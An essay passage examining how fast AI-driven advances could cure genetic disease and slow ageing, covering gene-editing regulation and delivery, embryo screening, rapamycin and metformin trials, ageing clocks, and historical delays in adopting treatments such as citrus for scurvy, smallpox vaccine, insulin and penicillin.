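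Beam Therapeutics, a base-editing company, thinks a new version would need about 10 percent of the work of a full application, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (2026). Beam would benefit from the FDA's proposed change, and no new version had passed review under it by mid-November. Developers must still test each combination of guide and editor for unintended edits. MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing* adds that the draft does not establish whether laboratory results predict outcomes in patients.

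The October draft covers different mutations in a single gene. In 2025 KJ's doctors described plans to go further, with one trial covering seven genes involved in removing ammonia. Each child would receive the same particles and editor with a different guide. A newly diagnosed baby could then join an existing trial, and safety data from one child would help doctors judge the risk for the next. A treatment that works for several of the genes might still need several licences.

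All of these proposals were still drafts in late 2026. The public comment period for the October document closed on 27 November. In June the FDA also proposed letting developers reuse manufacturing, laboratory and clinical data when they apply to test a new editor, according to its press release. If the agency adopts them all, the number of treatable mutations could grow far faster than ten a year, at least for diseases of the blood and liver.

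### Reaching cells outside the liver

Gene editing has advanced furthest in the blood and liver because doctors can reach them. They can take blood stem cells out of the body and edit them in a factory. The liver takes up fatty particles carrying RNA for the editor because the particles pick up a protein in the bloodstream that liver cells normally collect. The editor doesn't have to reach every liver cell. In CPS1 deficiency, for example, corrected cells can remove much of the ammonia even if they are a minority. Cells break down the RNA within days, so the editor has little time to make unintended changes to DNA, and doctors can give another dose.

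BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* reports that an Intellia gene editor that works in the liver succeeded in a late-stage trial against a rare swelling disorder, and that the FDA approved a Regeneron gene therapy for hearing loss. The hearing treatment works outside the liver because the inner ear, like the eye, is small and closed, and a surgeon can inject the virus directly into it.

Muscle makes up over a third of the body, and a treatment for muscular dystrophy has to reach most of it, including the heart. The viruses that carry the treatment can reach that much muscle only in very high doses. Two teenage boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure in 2025 after receiving a gene therapy of this kind. The usual virus also has room for only about 4,700 letters of DNA, fewer than a standard base editor needs, so scientists have to split the editor between two viruses or find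 a smaller editor. After one dose, most patients develop antibodies that block a second.

The brain is harder still to reach, because its blood vessels keep out nearly all large particles. In uniQure's treatment for Huntington's disease, surgeons inject a virus deep into the brain through thin tubes, an operation that takes many hours. In 2025 the company reported that the disease had progressed 75 percent more slowly over three years in 12 patients on the high dose than in similar untreated patients. The result is encouraging but not firm, because the group was small and the three-year comparison was not randomised. The surgery would also be hard to offer widely.

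An AI could design millions of new particles and viruses to get past these barriers, but scientists would have to test each one in living animals to see where it goes. One engineered virus, PHP.B, crossed into the brain of a common laboratory mouse extremely well. It failed in monkeys and some other mice because it depended on a protein that only certain mouse strains have in the right form. Better biological knowledge could have prevented that mistake. New delivery methods will still probably need several rounds of animal and human tests, whereas a new guide RNA for the liver needs very little invention.

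### Damage that an edit cannot undo

Correcting a gene stops it from causing further harm, but it does not bring back dead nerve cells or remove scars from an organ. This is clearest in spinal muscular atrophy, a single-gene disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The treatment Zolgensma supplies the missing gene in one infusion. In a trial in babies who already had symptoms, 13 of 22 could sit without support for 30 seconds at 18 months. In another, 14 babies with a similar genetic fault received the same treatment within six weeks of birth, before symptoms appeared, and all of them learned to sit.

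Many patients get a diagnosis too late for treatment to prevent damage. In a survey of European patients, people with rare diseases waited almost five years on average for a diagnosis. Sequencing every newborn's DNA would help, and AI could interpret the results. An edit might prevent further decline in adults who have lived with a genetic disease for decades, but they would also need some way to repair or replace damaged tissue. A forecast that medicine will "cure" genetic disease should therefore distinguish between babies born after the treatment arrives and patients who already have symptoms.

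### Preventing inherited disease before birth

Patients who receive gene editing can still pass the mutation to their children because the treatment does not change their eggs or sperm (KSL, *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*). Preventing this has to begin with the parents or the embryo.

Carrier testing finds healthy people with one faulty copy of a gene. If both partners carry a fault in the same gene, each child has a one in four chance of the disease. An Australian programme called Mackenzie's Mission tested 9,107 couples for about 750 severe conditions and found that 1.9 percent were at increased risk without knowing it. About three quarters of those couples took or planned steps to avoid having an affected child. Testing for Tay–Sachs, a fatal brain disease, has cut cases among Jewish families in North America by more than 90 percent since the 1970s.

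Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use IVF, in which clinics fertilise eggs in a laboratory, and have each embryo tested before pregnancy. For a disease that requires two faulty copies of a gene, three quarters of a carrier couple's embryos will be unaffected on average. For Huntington's disease, it is usually half. With five embryos, the chance that at least one is unaffected is 99.9 percent for the first kind of disease and 97 percent for Huntington's. The method already works, but it is expensive and demanding, and not every healthy embryo leads to a birth. If 1.9 percent of couples worldwide needed it, about 2.5 million births a year would require IVF, several times the number of IVF births now.

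Amodei expects embryo screening to prevent most genetic disease, which is technically plausible for diseases that parents can pass on. But many serious conditions come from new mutations that neither parent carries. In a large British study of children with severe, undiagnosed developmental disorders, such mutations caused an estimated 42 percent of cases. Carrier testing can't find these mutations, so clinics would have to read each embryo's whole genome from a few cells, and most parents would have to use IVF.

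Embryo editing would help fewer couples than its publicity suggests, because a couple with several embryos can nearly always choose an unaffected one. Couples would need editing only if all their embryos would inherit the disease, for instance because both parents have sickle cell disease. Such couples are rare, though successful treatments could make them more common by letting more patients grow up and have children.

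Embryo editing has improved since 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who was later imprisoned, announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* (Moran, June 2026) reports that researchers made precise changes in embryos without the chromosome damage that cutting DNA causes. The American start-up Origin Genomics hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Testing a few cells from an embryo cannot rule out a harmful edit in the others. Some harms might appear only in adulthood or in the next generation, so a convincing safety study could take decades. Many countries forbid pregnancies with edited embryos, and since 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for them.

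Even perfect prevention helps only people who have not been born yet. About 130 million babies are born each year into a population of over 8 billion, so a change at birth reaches about 1.6 percent of the population in its first year. The next table shows the best case, in which prevention is perfect and universal from the day transformative AI arrives. Its figures are based on the assumption that the same number of affected babies would otherwise be born each year.

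| Course of the disease | Fewer people with symptoms after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms from birth, death at 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Symptoms from birth, death at 50 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Symptoms from birth, death at 75 | 13% | 27% | 67% |
| Symptoms from 40, death at 55 | 0% | 0% | 67% |

Within a few years, prevention could end the diseases that kill small children. The last row of the table represents a disease like Huntington's, where the number of people with symptoms would not start to fall for 40 years, because everyone who will fall ill before then has already been born. If only half of parents took part, every percentage would be half as large.

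## Experiments and trials on slowing ageing

A gene editor corrects a known fault, and doctors can often tell within months whether the patient is better. Researchers who want to slow ageing, by contrast, disagree about what causes it. *The rodent aging interventions database (RAID)* (Peto, Floyd and colleagues, 2025) lists DNA damage, shortening chromosome ends and the build-up of worn-out cells among the competing explanations. A longer life, the result that matters, can also take decades to observe.

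Many drugs lengthen the lives of sick people, but nobody has yet proved that any treatment slows human ageing. Insilico's Alex Zhavoronkov made much the same point to Fortune (2024), citing rapamycin, which works in mice. Forecasts of very long lives depend on a treatment that slows ageing, because curing all circulatory disease, diabetes and cancer would add only about 16 years.

### Rapamycin in mice

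Bacteria from the soil of Easter Island make rapamycin, which doctors use to stop patients rejecting transplanted organs. The drug blocks mTOR, a protein that makes cells grow when food is plentiful. Lamming (2026) explains in *Bench to bedside* that worms, flies and mice with less active mTOR live longer.

The best evidence comes from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging set up to check claims that treatments extend life. Laboratories in Michigan, Maine and Texas each test the same compound in genetically mixed mice, according to *mTOR Inhibition*. This design protects against errors at one site and results that hold for only one inbred strain. The programme has found no benefit from several popular supplements, including green tea extract, curcumin and resveratrol (AARP's *Can a Single Pill Keep You Healthy to 100?*).

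Researchers began the rapamycin experiment in 2006 and published it in 2009. They had trouble making a form of the drug that stayed active in food, so the mice were already 20 months old when treatment began, or about 60 in human terms. Even so, the age by which 90 percent of the mice had died rose by 14 percent in females and 9 percent in males. Researchers use this age as a measure of maximum lifespan. As Scientific American points out, it is better evidence of slower ageing than average lifespan, which an antibiotic could raise just by preventing early deaths.

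Later experiments started when the mice were nine months old and compared doses. The table uses figures from Lamming's review to show the change in median lifespan, the age by which half the mice had died.

| Rapamycin in food (parts per million) | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | +3% (could be chance) | +16% |
| 14 | +13% | +21% |
| 42 | +23% | +26% |

At least twelve other research groups have tested rapamycin in mice, and most found that it lengthened their lives. The reason is less clear. Most laboratory mice die of cancer, and rapamycin suppresses tumours. One detailed study of male mice concluded that this was the drug's main effect and that treated mice aged as fast as untreated ones. But other researchers found less age-related damage in the heart, liver and tendons of treated mice, according to *Rapamycin‐mediated mouse lifespan extension*. If rapamycin lengthens life mostly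 by preventing cancer, people would gain much less than mice, since curing every human cancer would add only about three years to average lifespan.

Other drugs extend lifespan in mice, but often much more in one sex. Acarbose, a diabetes drug, raised median lifespan by 22 percent in males and 5 percent in females (*Geroscience‐guided repurposing of FDA‐approved drugs to target aging*). Combinations of drugs have the largest effects. Rapamycin with trametinib, a cancer drug, raised median lifespan by 27 percent in males and 35 percent in females.

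Transformative AI could design thousands of such combinations, but testing their effect on lifespan in mice would still require following the animals until they die. This takes about two years if the mice are middle-aged at the start, and a little over a year if they are 20 months old. Worms live only a few weeks but are a poor substitute. ScienceBlog (2025) describes an analysis in which the correlation between a drug's effects in simple animals and in mammals was only 0.28, low enough that it could be due to chance.

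### Amodei's claim about rats

To support his prediction of a doubled lifespan, Amodei writes that there are already drugs that "increase maximum lifespan in rats by 25-50% with limited ill effects." The evidence for this is weak. Peto and colleagues' database contains 121 studies reporting longer lives in mice or rats. The largest gain was in rats fed C60, a ball-shaped carbon molecule, in olive oil. Their maximum lifespan rose by 870 days, but only six rats were treated and nobody had replicated the result. In 1988 the pharmacologist Joseph Knoll reported that selegiline, a Parkinson's drug, raised rats' maximum lifespan by almost 40 percent. Later experiments found much smaller gains or none.

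Large percentage gains in lifespan can also come from unhealthy comparison groups. In one study in Lamming's review, rapamycin raised the median lifespan of male mice by 43 percent, but the untreated males lived a median of only 509 days, compared with about 800 in most other experiments. Any treatment that protected them from whatever was killing them early would have produced a large percentage gain.

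It would be safer to claim that drugs have raised the median lifespan of mice by about 10 to 35 percent. This still supports Amodei's broader point that ageing in mammals can be changed, but gives much less support to the idea that human lifespan could double, which would be a far larger change than any replicated drug result in mammals.

### Why two monkey studies disagreed

Before rapamycin, the best-known way to lengthen an animal's life was calorie restriction, feeding it much less than usual without causing malnutrition. Two American teams began testing this in rhesus monkeys in the late 1980s, the University of Wisconsin with 76 animals and the National Institute on Aging with 121. Both aimed to cut calories by about 30 percent.

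In 2009 the Wisconsin team reported that 13 percent of the restricted monkeys had died of age-related causes, compared with 37 percent of the others. Three years later the National Institute on Aging reported no difference in survival. The teams then pooled their records and in 2017 published a joint explanation:

- Wisconsin's comparison monkeys ate as much as they liked. The institute gave its comparison monkeys fixed portions to prevent obesity, so they were already eating moderately.
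- Sugar made up about 28 percent of the Wisconsin food but only 4 percent of the institute's.
- The institute put some monkeys on the diet while they were still young, and these gained no survival benefit.

The Wisconsin study had therefore compared restricted monkeys with overfed ones. The combined results suggest that avoiding overeating helps a great deal and that eating still less adds little. A better planner might have foreseen the problem with the diets, but the studies had run for over twenty years before the results revealed it, and a corrected version would take about as long.

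Smaller monkeys and dogs have shorter lives, so studies of them take less time. In a study of 66 marmosets, which rarely live past 15, preliminary results suggest that animals on rapamycin lived 15 percent longer. In a trial called TRIAD, large, middle-aged pet dogs receive rapamycin or a placebo for three years. The trial had enrolled 158 dogs by 2025 and has no results yet. The American company Loyal is testing a pill called LOY-002 in about 1,300 older dogs. It is meant to lengthen their healthy lives by slowing ageing, according to *Company Develops Drug That Allegedly Slows Biological Aging in Dogs* (Spooky, 2026).

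Pet dogs are a useful intermediate step because they share their owners' homes and get many of the same diseases. But a drug that works in dogs would still need human trials, because people already live several times as long and may have better natural defences against whatever the drug prevents.

### Rapamycin and metformin in people

Human trials of rapamycin have been short and small. In the most encouraging ones, people over 65 took low doses of everolimus, a close relative, for six weeks and then responded better to a flu vaccine. A similar drug, RTB101, later reduced laboratory-confirmed respiratory infections but did not make people less likely to fall ill with symptoms.

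In a 48-week trial called PEARL, rapamycin did not reduce abdominal fat, the main measure. Women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain. The specially made capsules delivered only about a third of the intended dose. In another trial, 40 inactive adults began exercising, and after 13 weeks those on rapamycin could stand up from a chair fewer times than those on a placebo. Rapamycin can also raise blood sugar and the risk of infection. An estimated 18,000 Americans take it anyway in the hope of living longer, but researchers cannot tell from their experience whether it works because there is no randomised comparison group.

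Larger trials are planned. One will enrol 726 people aged 60 to 65 and compare rapamycin, two diabetes drugs and a placebo for at least a year. Another will follow people over 65 for three years. The trials will measure strength, movement and other abilities, but they are too small and short to show whether people live longer.

The geneticist Nir Barzilai, whom TIME's *An Antiaging Medicine Could Already Exist* (2026) credits with promoting the use of existing drugs against ageing, designed a more ambitious trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes pill. The trial, called TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), was supposed to give metformin or a placebo to 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years. Researchers would record deaths and the first time a participant had a heart attack, stroke, cancer, dementia or another major disease of age. Because these diseases are more common than deaths,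 the trial could be smaller than one that counted only deaths.

Barzilai and his colleagues discussed their plan for a metformin trial with the FDA in 2015. Scientific American's *Does Aging Have an Off Switch?* once expected the trial to begin within the year, but a decade after the meeting Barzilai was still looking for money. The estimated cost of $30 million to $50 million is low for a trial of this size, but metformin is out of patent, so no company could recover the cost.

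The evidence for metformin has weakened. It did not clearly lengthen the lives of mice in the Interventions Testing Program. Live Well News' *Lifestyle cut chronic disease. Metformin did not* (2026) reports on 1,173 people from an American diabetes prevention trial, two decades after it began. Those assigned to diet and exercise had accumulated fewer illnesses than the placebo group, while those assigned to metformin had not. Some people in the placebo group later took metformin for diabetes, which may have partly hidden a benefit. Had TAME started in 2016, researchers would probably know by now whether metformin works. A rich AI company could easily pay for a hundred such trials, but each would still take six years.

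### How long a mortality trial would take

Researchers need about 65 deaths to detect a treatment that halves the death rate, according to the trial-size formula used earlier. The table shows how many participants a trial would need to reach that number, assuming the treatment works from the first day and the risk of death stays constant.

| Risk of death without treatment | Followed for 1 year | For 3 years | For 10 years |
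|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year (just under age 70) | 4,300 people | 1,450 | 430 |
| 0.2% a year (early forties) | 43,000 | 14,400 | 4,300 |

The trial in older people would need 1,450 participants for three years, which is well within the range of an ordinary phase 3 trial. The trial in younger people would need 4,300 for ten years, which would still be affordable. But neither could show what happens 30 years after someone starts treatment. The benefit might fade, or the drug might cause cancers that take two decades to grow. After 30 years, most of the older participants would have died, and the younger ones would only just have reached their seventies, when most of the benefit should appear.

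The assumption that deaths halve at once is also generous. Suppose a drug halves the speed of ageing, so that the risk of death doubles every 16 years instead of every eight. A treated 70-year-old starts with the same risk as an untreated one, and the treated group's death rate takes 16 years to fall to half the untreated group's. Some treatments do act much faster. In 2003 William Mair and colleagues found that fruit flies put on a restricted diet in middle age had, within two days, the same low death rate as flies that had eaten little all their lives.

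By the same formula, a three-year trial of this drug in people just under 70 would need roughly 100,000 participants, and a ten-year trial about 2,200. Yet the drug would add about 17 years to a 50-year-old's life expectancy, compared with seven for a drug that immediately halved death rates. Short trials therefore favour treatments that help immediately and could miss one that adds more years of life in the long run.

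Regulators could let some people use a treatment without waiting 30 years for safety results. A 75-year-old might reasonably start after a three-year trial, because a cancer that would appear at 105 is of little concern to them, but a healthy 35-year-old has more reason to wait. The oldest people could therefore get ageing treatments first, while researchers continued to monitor them for delayed harm.

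### What an ageing clock measures

Trials could be shorter if a biomarker of ageing reliably showed within a year or two whether a treatment had slowed or reversed ageing. Shorter trials would speed up research as well as approval. Amodei guesses that such biomarkers might be the most important thing the field needs.

The most common candidates are called ageing clocks. Many use DNA methylation, small chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses and that change with age. Researchers measure the tags at many places in the DNA of people whose ages they know. A computer then finds the weights that best predict age in a formula like this:

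predicted age = c + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Each m is the share of DNA copies tagged at one place, each w is the weight given to that place, and c is a constant. In 2013 the geneticist Steve Horvath published a clock that used 353 places and worked in most tissues, with a typical error of under four years. If the clock predicts an age of 57 for a 50-year-old, researchers may say that this person has aged faster than average.

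But predicting age is different from measuring ageing. A clock that predicted age perfectly would give every 50-year-old the same result, so it couldn't show which of them were likely to die sooner. Researchers therefore trained newer clocks on other data, such as the time until people died (GrimAge) or how quickly 19 measures of health changed over two decades in about 1,000 New Zealanders born in the same year (DunedinPACE).

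These clocks do help predict death in large groups, but a trial needs more than that. To replace deaths as the outcome, a clock would have to pass three tests:

1. People with a higher clock age must die sooner than others of the same age.
2. Treatments that lengthen life must lower the clock age, and useless treatments must leave it alone.
3. The size of the change must predict how much longer people live, across several kinds of treatment.

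LDL cholesterol passed similar tests in decades of heart trials, but no comparable set of trials exists for ageing. Scientists want to use a validated ageing clock to find a successful treatment, but they can't validate one until they have a treatment that works.

Researchers could partly get around this by using stored blood samples from some old trials of drugs that reduced deaths, such as statins, to check whether a clock would have predicted the results. AI could do the analysis in days once it had the samples. Researchers could also validate clocks in mice within a few years. Neither method would prove that a clock works for a new kind of treatment in people.

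A treatment could change a clock without lengthening life, much as hair dye makes someone look younger. The tags may be by-products of ageing rather than causes, so removing them might not slow it. Blood is a mixture of cell types whose proportions change with age, so a drug that altered the mixture could lower the clock age without rejuvenating any cells. Clocks also react to short-term stress. In one study, patients' clock ages rose around emergency hip surgery and fell back within days.

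Different clocks can also give different results for the same people. In a two-year American trial called CALERIE, 220 healthy adults either ate normally or tried to cut their calories by a quarter. The restricted group managed about half of that cut. Their pace of ageing, as measured by DunedinPACE, slowed by 2 to 3 percent, but their GrimAge did not change significantly. The trial could not use deaths to test which clock was right, because the participants were too young and too few.

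A drug can improve a promising biomarker without preventing the disease linked to it. Griffin (2026), in *The Best of 2026, the deep dive*, describes a recent example, a drug that cut a particle linked to heart disease by about 78 percent without reducing heart attacks. AI could make this problem worse. If it searched millions of molecules for the one that lowered an ageing clock most, it would tend to find molecules that lowered the reading because of the clock's errors. Amodei seems aware of this, since he asks for "non-Goodhart-able" biomarkers. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it.

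### Can a regulator approve a drug for ageing?

Neither American nor European regulators have approved a drug to slow ageing in humans, and there is no standard trial for one. People often blame this on ageing not being officially classed as a disease. The World Health Organization planned to include "old age" in its latest classification of diseases, but after protests that this would encourage discrimination, it used "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity" instead. The 726-person rapamycin trial will use intrinsic capacity, a person's combined physical and mental abilities, as its main measure.

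The label probably matters less than the lack of an agreed measure. Regulators already approve statins and vaccines for people who are not ill, because trials show that these prevent illness. A company could seek approval for a drug that delays several diseases, or that lowers the risk of death, without mentioning ageing. TAME's designers chose their list of diseases for this reason, and left the 2015 meeting believing the FDA would accept it. But Aging-US's *Metformin Emerges as a Promising Candidate* (2026) quotes a review that still lists which outcome measures and populations to use among the questions researchers have to answer.

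The FDA has gone further for dogs, agreeing in 2025 that Loyal had shown a reasonable expectation that its drug LOY-002 would lengthen the lives of older dogs. This is one requirement for conditional approval, which lets a company sell an animal drug while it finishes proving that the drug works. The FDA has no equivalent for common conditions in people, though accelerated approval would serve a similar purpose if the agency accepted an ageing clock as a surrogate endpoint.

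Companies can also avoid the question by first developing a drug for a single disease. Once the drug is on the market, American doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, as they already do with rapamycin. That would make an ageing treatment available years sooner, but insurers often refuse to pay for such use, and the company would have little reason to fund a trial of whether the drug extended life.

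### Repairing damage instead of slowing it

Even a perfect drug for slowing ageing would leave an 80-year-old with the body of an 80-year-old. Repair could help people who are already old. Biologists at the Weizmann Institute in Israel describe the difference with a simple model in *extending maximal human lifespan*, a textbook chapter that compares damage to rubbish, which houses produce and trucks remove. In mathematical form, with X for the amount of damage and t for age:

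change in X per year = ηt − βX/(κ + X) + random variation

The first term is the production of damage, which grows with age because the body accumulates sources of damage. The second is removal, which can never exceed β because the body's capacity to remove damage saturates. κ is the amount of damage at which removal runs at half its maximum rate. In the model, a person dies when the amount of damage, X, passes a threshold. Slowing ageing means lowering η, so that new sources of damage appear less quickly, while raising β is one way to repair damage.

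The model is highly simplified, but it suggests that better removal of damage could help old people soon after treatment. It also suggests that the benefit of a single clean-up would not last, because the body would keep producing damage.

One form of repair is to kill senescent cells, worn-out cells that no longer divide but release harmful substances. In 2018 American researchers treated mice aged 24 to 27 months with two drugs that kill these cells. This lengthened the mice's remaining lives by 36 percent, but their whole lifespan by only about 6 percent. Fisetin, a plant compound that researchers hoped would also remove senescent cells, did not lengthen life in the Interventions Testing Program. A Unity Biotechnology drug meant to kill senescent cells failed to relieve knee arthritis in a human trial in 2020.

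Partial reprogramming is more ambitious. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. In a living organ, cells reset this way would stop doing their jobs and could form tumours. David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard therefore left out the gene most closely linked to cancer and used the other three, hoping to make cells younger without changing their type. Sinclair thinks ageing is largely a loss of the chemical instructions that control which genes each cell uses, as Griffin (2026) explains in *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*. In 2020 his team reported that the three genes restored some vision in old mice and in mice with damaged optic nerves.

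Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, treated the first patient in June 2026 (Ledford, *World-first*, 2026). Its treatment, ER-100, uses a virus to carry the three genes into one eye of people with glaucoma, a disease that destroys the optic nerve. The genes are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline. By October three people had received ER-100, all at the first dose level (The Biotech Times, *Life Biosciences reports Phase 1 ER-100 data in glaucoma*, 2026). It appeared safe, and two of them had early signs of better vision (Park, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, 2026). Vision test results vary from one visit to the next, so two improvements among three patients are weak evidence.

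The main safety worry is that the genes may stay slightly active after the patient stops the antibiotic, and eventually cause a tumour. *全球首例人体内细胞重编程抗衰老疗法开始临床试验，治疗青光眼* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports this concern and quotes the biologist Matt Kaeberlein, who sees great potential but also a high chance of catastrophic side effects. The company chose the eye partly because doctors can watch it closely and little of the treatment spreads to the rest of the body. It is not currently trying to rejuvenate the whole body, which would require reaching organs that are still hard to treat with gene therapy.

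There is little evidence yet that reprogramming lengthens life. In one experiment, 124-week-old mice that received the three genes lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with 8.9 for untreated mice. The treatment roughly doubled their remaining life, but they were already so old that their whole lives were only about 7 percent longer.

### How feasible either approach looks

The strongest reason for optimism is that slow ageing and the reversal of ageing both already occur in nature. Some turtles and whales live for about 200 years, so mammals and other vertebrates can age much more slowly than people do. Every baby grows from cells that have spent decades in its parents' bodies, yet starts life young, so an early embryo evidently removes or resets much of the damage of ageing. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, says that changing a mouse's diet or a single gene can greatly lengthen its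 life.

But whales evolved long lives through changes to many genes over millions of years, whereas doctors have to treat adults whose bodies have already developed. Embryos can also discard defective cells or fail to develop, while any treatment for an adult brain has to preserve the cells that hold memories.

The mouse results may not carry over well to humans either. Leaving aside the C60 study, nine of the ten largest gains in Peto and colleagues' database came from restricting calories or interfering with growth hormone and related signals. People with Laron syndrome, an inherited insensitivity to growth hormone, resemble some of these long-lived mice and rarely get cancer or diabetes, but they do not seem to live unusually long. Humans outlive every other primate, so evolution may already have made many of the easy improvements.

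A trial could quickly confirm that repair works. Suppose a treatment gave 80-year-olds the death rate of 60-year-olds, a cut of about 82 percent. A one-year trial of roughly 350 people could detect the benefit, although regulators would want thousands of participants to check for side effects. If scientists had such a treatment ready for human testing, they could plausibly know within three or four years that it worked. Nobody has reliably achieved anything similar in mice, where the experiment would take about a year.

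## How long past medical advances took to reach patients

Even if researchers proved within four years that a treatment for ageing worked, death rates would fall only as people received it. In rich countries, most people who needed insulin were taking it within about two years of its first success, while smallpox vaccination took 180 years to eradicate the disease. Both treatments worked extremely well, so something other than effectiveness must explain the difference.

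The table gives dates for eleven well-known advances. It has separate columns for general use in rich countries and worldwide, where "general use" means use by most of the people who could benefit.

| Advance | First insight | First working treatment | General use, rich countries | General use, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus for scurvy | 1601 | 1747 | 1795 (Royal Navy) | No clear date |
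| Smallpox vaccine | 1774 | 1796 | Mid-19th century | 1970s |
| Insulin | 1889 | 1922 | About 1924 | Not yet |
| Penicillin | 1928 | 1941 | About 1946 | No clear date |
| Monoclonal antibodies | 1975 | 1986 | 2000s | Not yet |
| Antibiotics for stomach ulcers | 1982 | 1988 | Late 1990s | No clear date |
| Statins | 1973 | 1994 | About 2010 | Not yet |
| HIV drug combinations | 1983 | 1996 | About 1998 | 2016 |
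| GLP-1 drugs | 1987 | 2005 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Hepatitis C cures | 1989 | 2013 | Not yet in the United States | Not yet |
| mRNA vaccines | 1990 | 2020 | 2021 | Not yet in the poorest countries |

The discovery lag, from first insight to first working treatment, ranges from 6 to 146 years, with a median of 21. That median depends on which event counts as the first insight for each treatment. In the table, the lag for statins is 21 years, counted from 1973, when the Japanese biochemist Akira Endo found the first one in a mould. An equally reasonable starting point is 1913, when a Russian scientist showed that feeding rabbits cholesterol clogged their arteries, which would make the lag 81 years.

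### Scurvy: a cure that nobody could explain

On the first English voyage to India, James Lancaster's ship happened to carry some bottles of lemon juice. His crew had little trouble with scurvy, while Portuguese ships on the route suffered catastrophic losses (Lloyd, 1963). According to *Sailors' scurvy before and after James Lind* (Baron, 2009), some sailors and ships' doctors used citrus fruit over the next century and a half, but university-trained physicians who had never seen the disease or its cure kept reviewing the conflicting literature.

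In May 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind compared six treatments in 12 sailors with scurvy, giving each treatment to two men. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest, and one was fit for duty within six days. Yet the Royal Navy did not order lemon juice for its crews until 1795.

The James Lind Library, a history of medical testing, argues that naval officials did not act unreasonably for the first thirty years. Lind's book was one of many suggestions they were receiving about scurvy. He also recommended vegetables that probably did not work, and he advised boiling the juice down to a concentrate so that it would keep at sea. Boiling destroyed much of the vitamin C, so later observers saw no benefit. Captain James Cook then returned from long voyages with very little scurvy, largely because he kept finding fresh vegetables, but he credited malt, which was cheap and easy to store.

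Ships' records from the American War of Independence began to change opinion. The physician Gilbert Blane asked for a daily ration of lemon juice, but the Admiralty replied that his evidence was weak and lemons were too expensive, according to Hektoen International. In the 1790s, ships carrying lemon juice reached Madras after 19 weeks at sea without scurvy, and the Admiralty ordered the ration. The naval hospital at Haslar received two cases of scurvy in the last four years of the Napoleonic Wars, compared with the 1,146 Lind had seen in his first two years there.

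The navy later lost the cure by accident. In the 1860s it switched to cheaper limes, which contain about half as much vitamin C, according to the BBC's *James Lind*. Scurvy returned, especially on polar expeditions. Until scientists identified vitamin C around 1930, nobody could explain why boiling ruined the juice or why guinea pigs got scurvy but rats did not, two puzzles listed in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*.

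Transformative AI could have avoided most of this delay, although the Admiralty would still have needed persuading to pay for lemons. Scurvy patients improve within days of effective treatment, so a trial in a few hundred sailors could have compared fresh juice, boiled juice and malt in a few weeks.

### Smallpox: 170 years without a global programme

Before vaccination, doctors practised variolation: they put material from a smallpox sore into a healthy person's skin. This usually caused a mild case and gave lasting protection, but it killed some people and could start outbreaks. In 1774 an English farmer, Benjamin Jesty, deliberately gave his family cowpox, a much milder disease that milkmaids believed protected them from smallpox. Edward Jenner tested the idea on a boy in 1796 and published his results in 1798.

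Smallpox vaccination reached several continents within a decade, although keeping the vaccine alive was hard. A Spanish expedition took the vaccine to the Americas in 1803 by infecting 22 orphan boys in turn during the voyage. By the 1950s manufacturers could make a freeze-dried vaccine that needed no refrigeration. Google Arts & Culture attributes the survival of smallpox outside rich countries to the lack of a large, coordinated international programme.

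Smallpox disappeared from North America in 1952 and Europe in 1953, but from South America only in 1971, Asia in 1975 and Africa in 1977, according to RTÉ. WHO launched its intensified campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later, in Somalia. Teams searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case, so they did not have to reach everyone.

The eradication of smallpox shows how fast a determined campaign can work, and Amodei cites it as a reason for optimism about distributing AI's medical advances. But smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because one dose of vaccine protected people for years, anyone could recognise the rash, and no animal carried the virus. Vaccination could also stop once the virus was gone, whereas each new generation would need treatment for ageing.

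### Insulin and penicillin: fast adoption after a slow start

In 1889 two researchers in Strasbourg removed a dog's pancreas and found that the animal developed diabetes. Scientists then spent three decades failing to extract the missing substance, insulin, in a usable form. In January 1922 doctors in Toronto injected a pancreatic extract into Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old boy dying of diabetes. The first batch was too impure, but a better one 12 days later lowered his blood sugar. The drug company Eli Lilly soon learned to make insulin in bulk, and by late 1923 about 25,000 Americans were taking it.

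Doctors needed little persuasion to use insulin, because children who had been starving to death gained weight within weeks. But about half of the people with type 2 diabetes who need insulin still go without it. The barriers identified in WHO's *Keeping the 100-year-old promise* (2021) include high prices, few producers and weak health systems, according to UN News' *Insulin still out of reach for many 100 years after its discovery*. Many countries also lack blood glucose meters and test strips, according to Health Policy Watch's *Five Years after Landmark Diabetes Initiative*. Without these, patients cannot safely adjust their dose.

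The longest delay in getting penicillin to patients came before anyone had a usable drug. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but he could not purify the active substance. *History Repeating*, a 2026 paper on delayed adoption in medicine, attributes the following decade of neglect to this problem, limited funding and a lack of commercial interest. In 1930 a doctor in Sheffield, Cecil Paine, cured several eye infections with crude penicillin but never published the results.

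A team at Oxford took up work on penicillin in 1939. In February 1941 it treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved within a day, but the team ran out of penicillin after five days, despite recovering some from his urine to use again, and he died. American government scientists and drug companies then found a more productive strain on a mouldy melon and learned to grow it in large tanks. American output rose about eightyfold between 1943 and 1944, and ordinary patients could get the drug from 1945.

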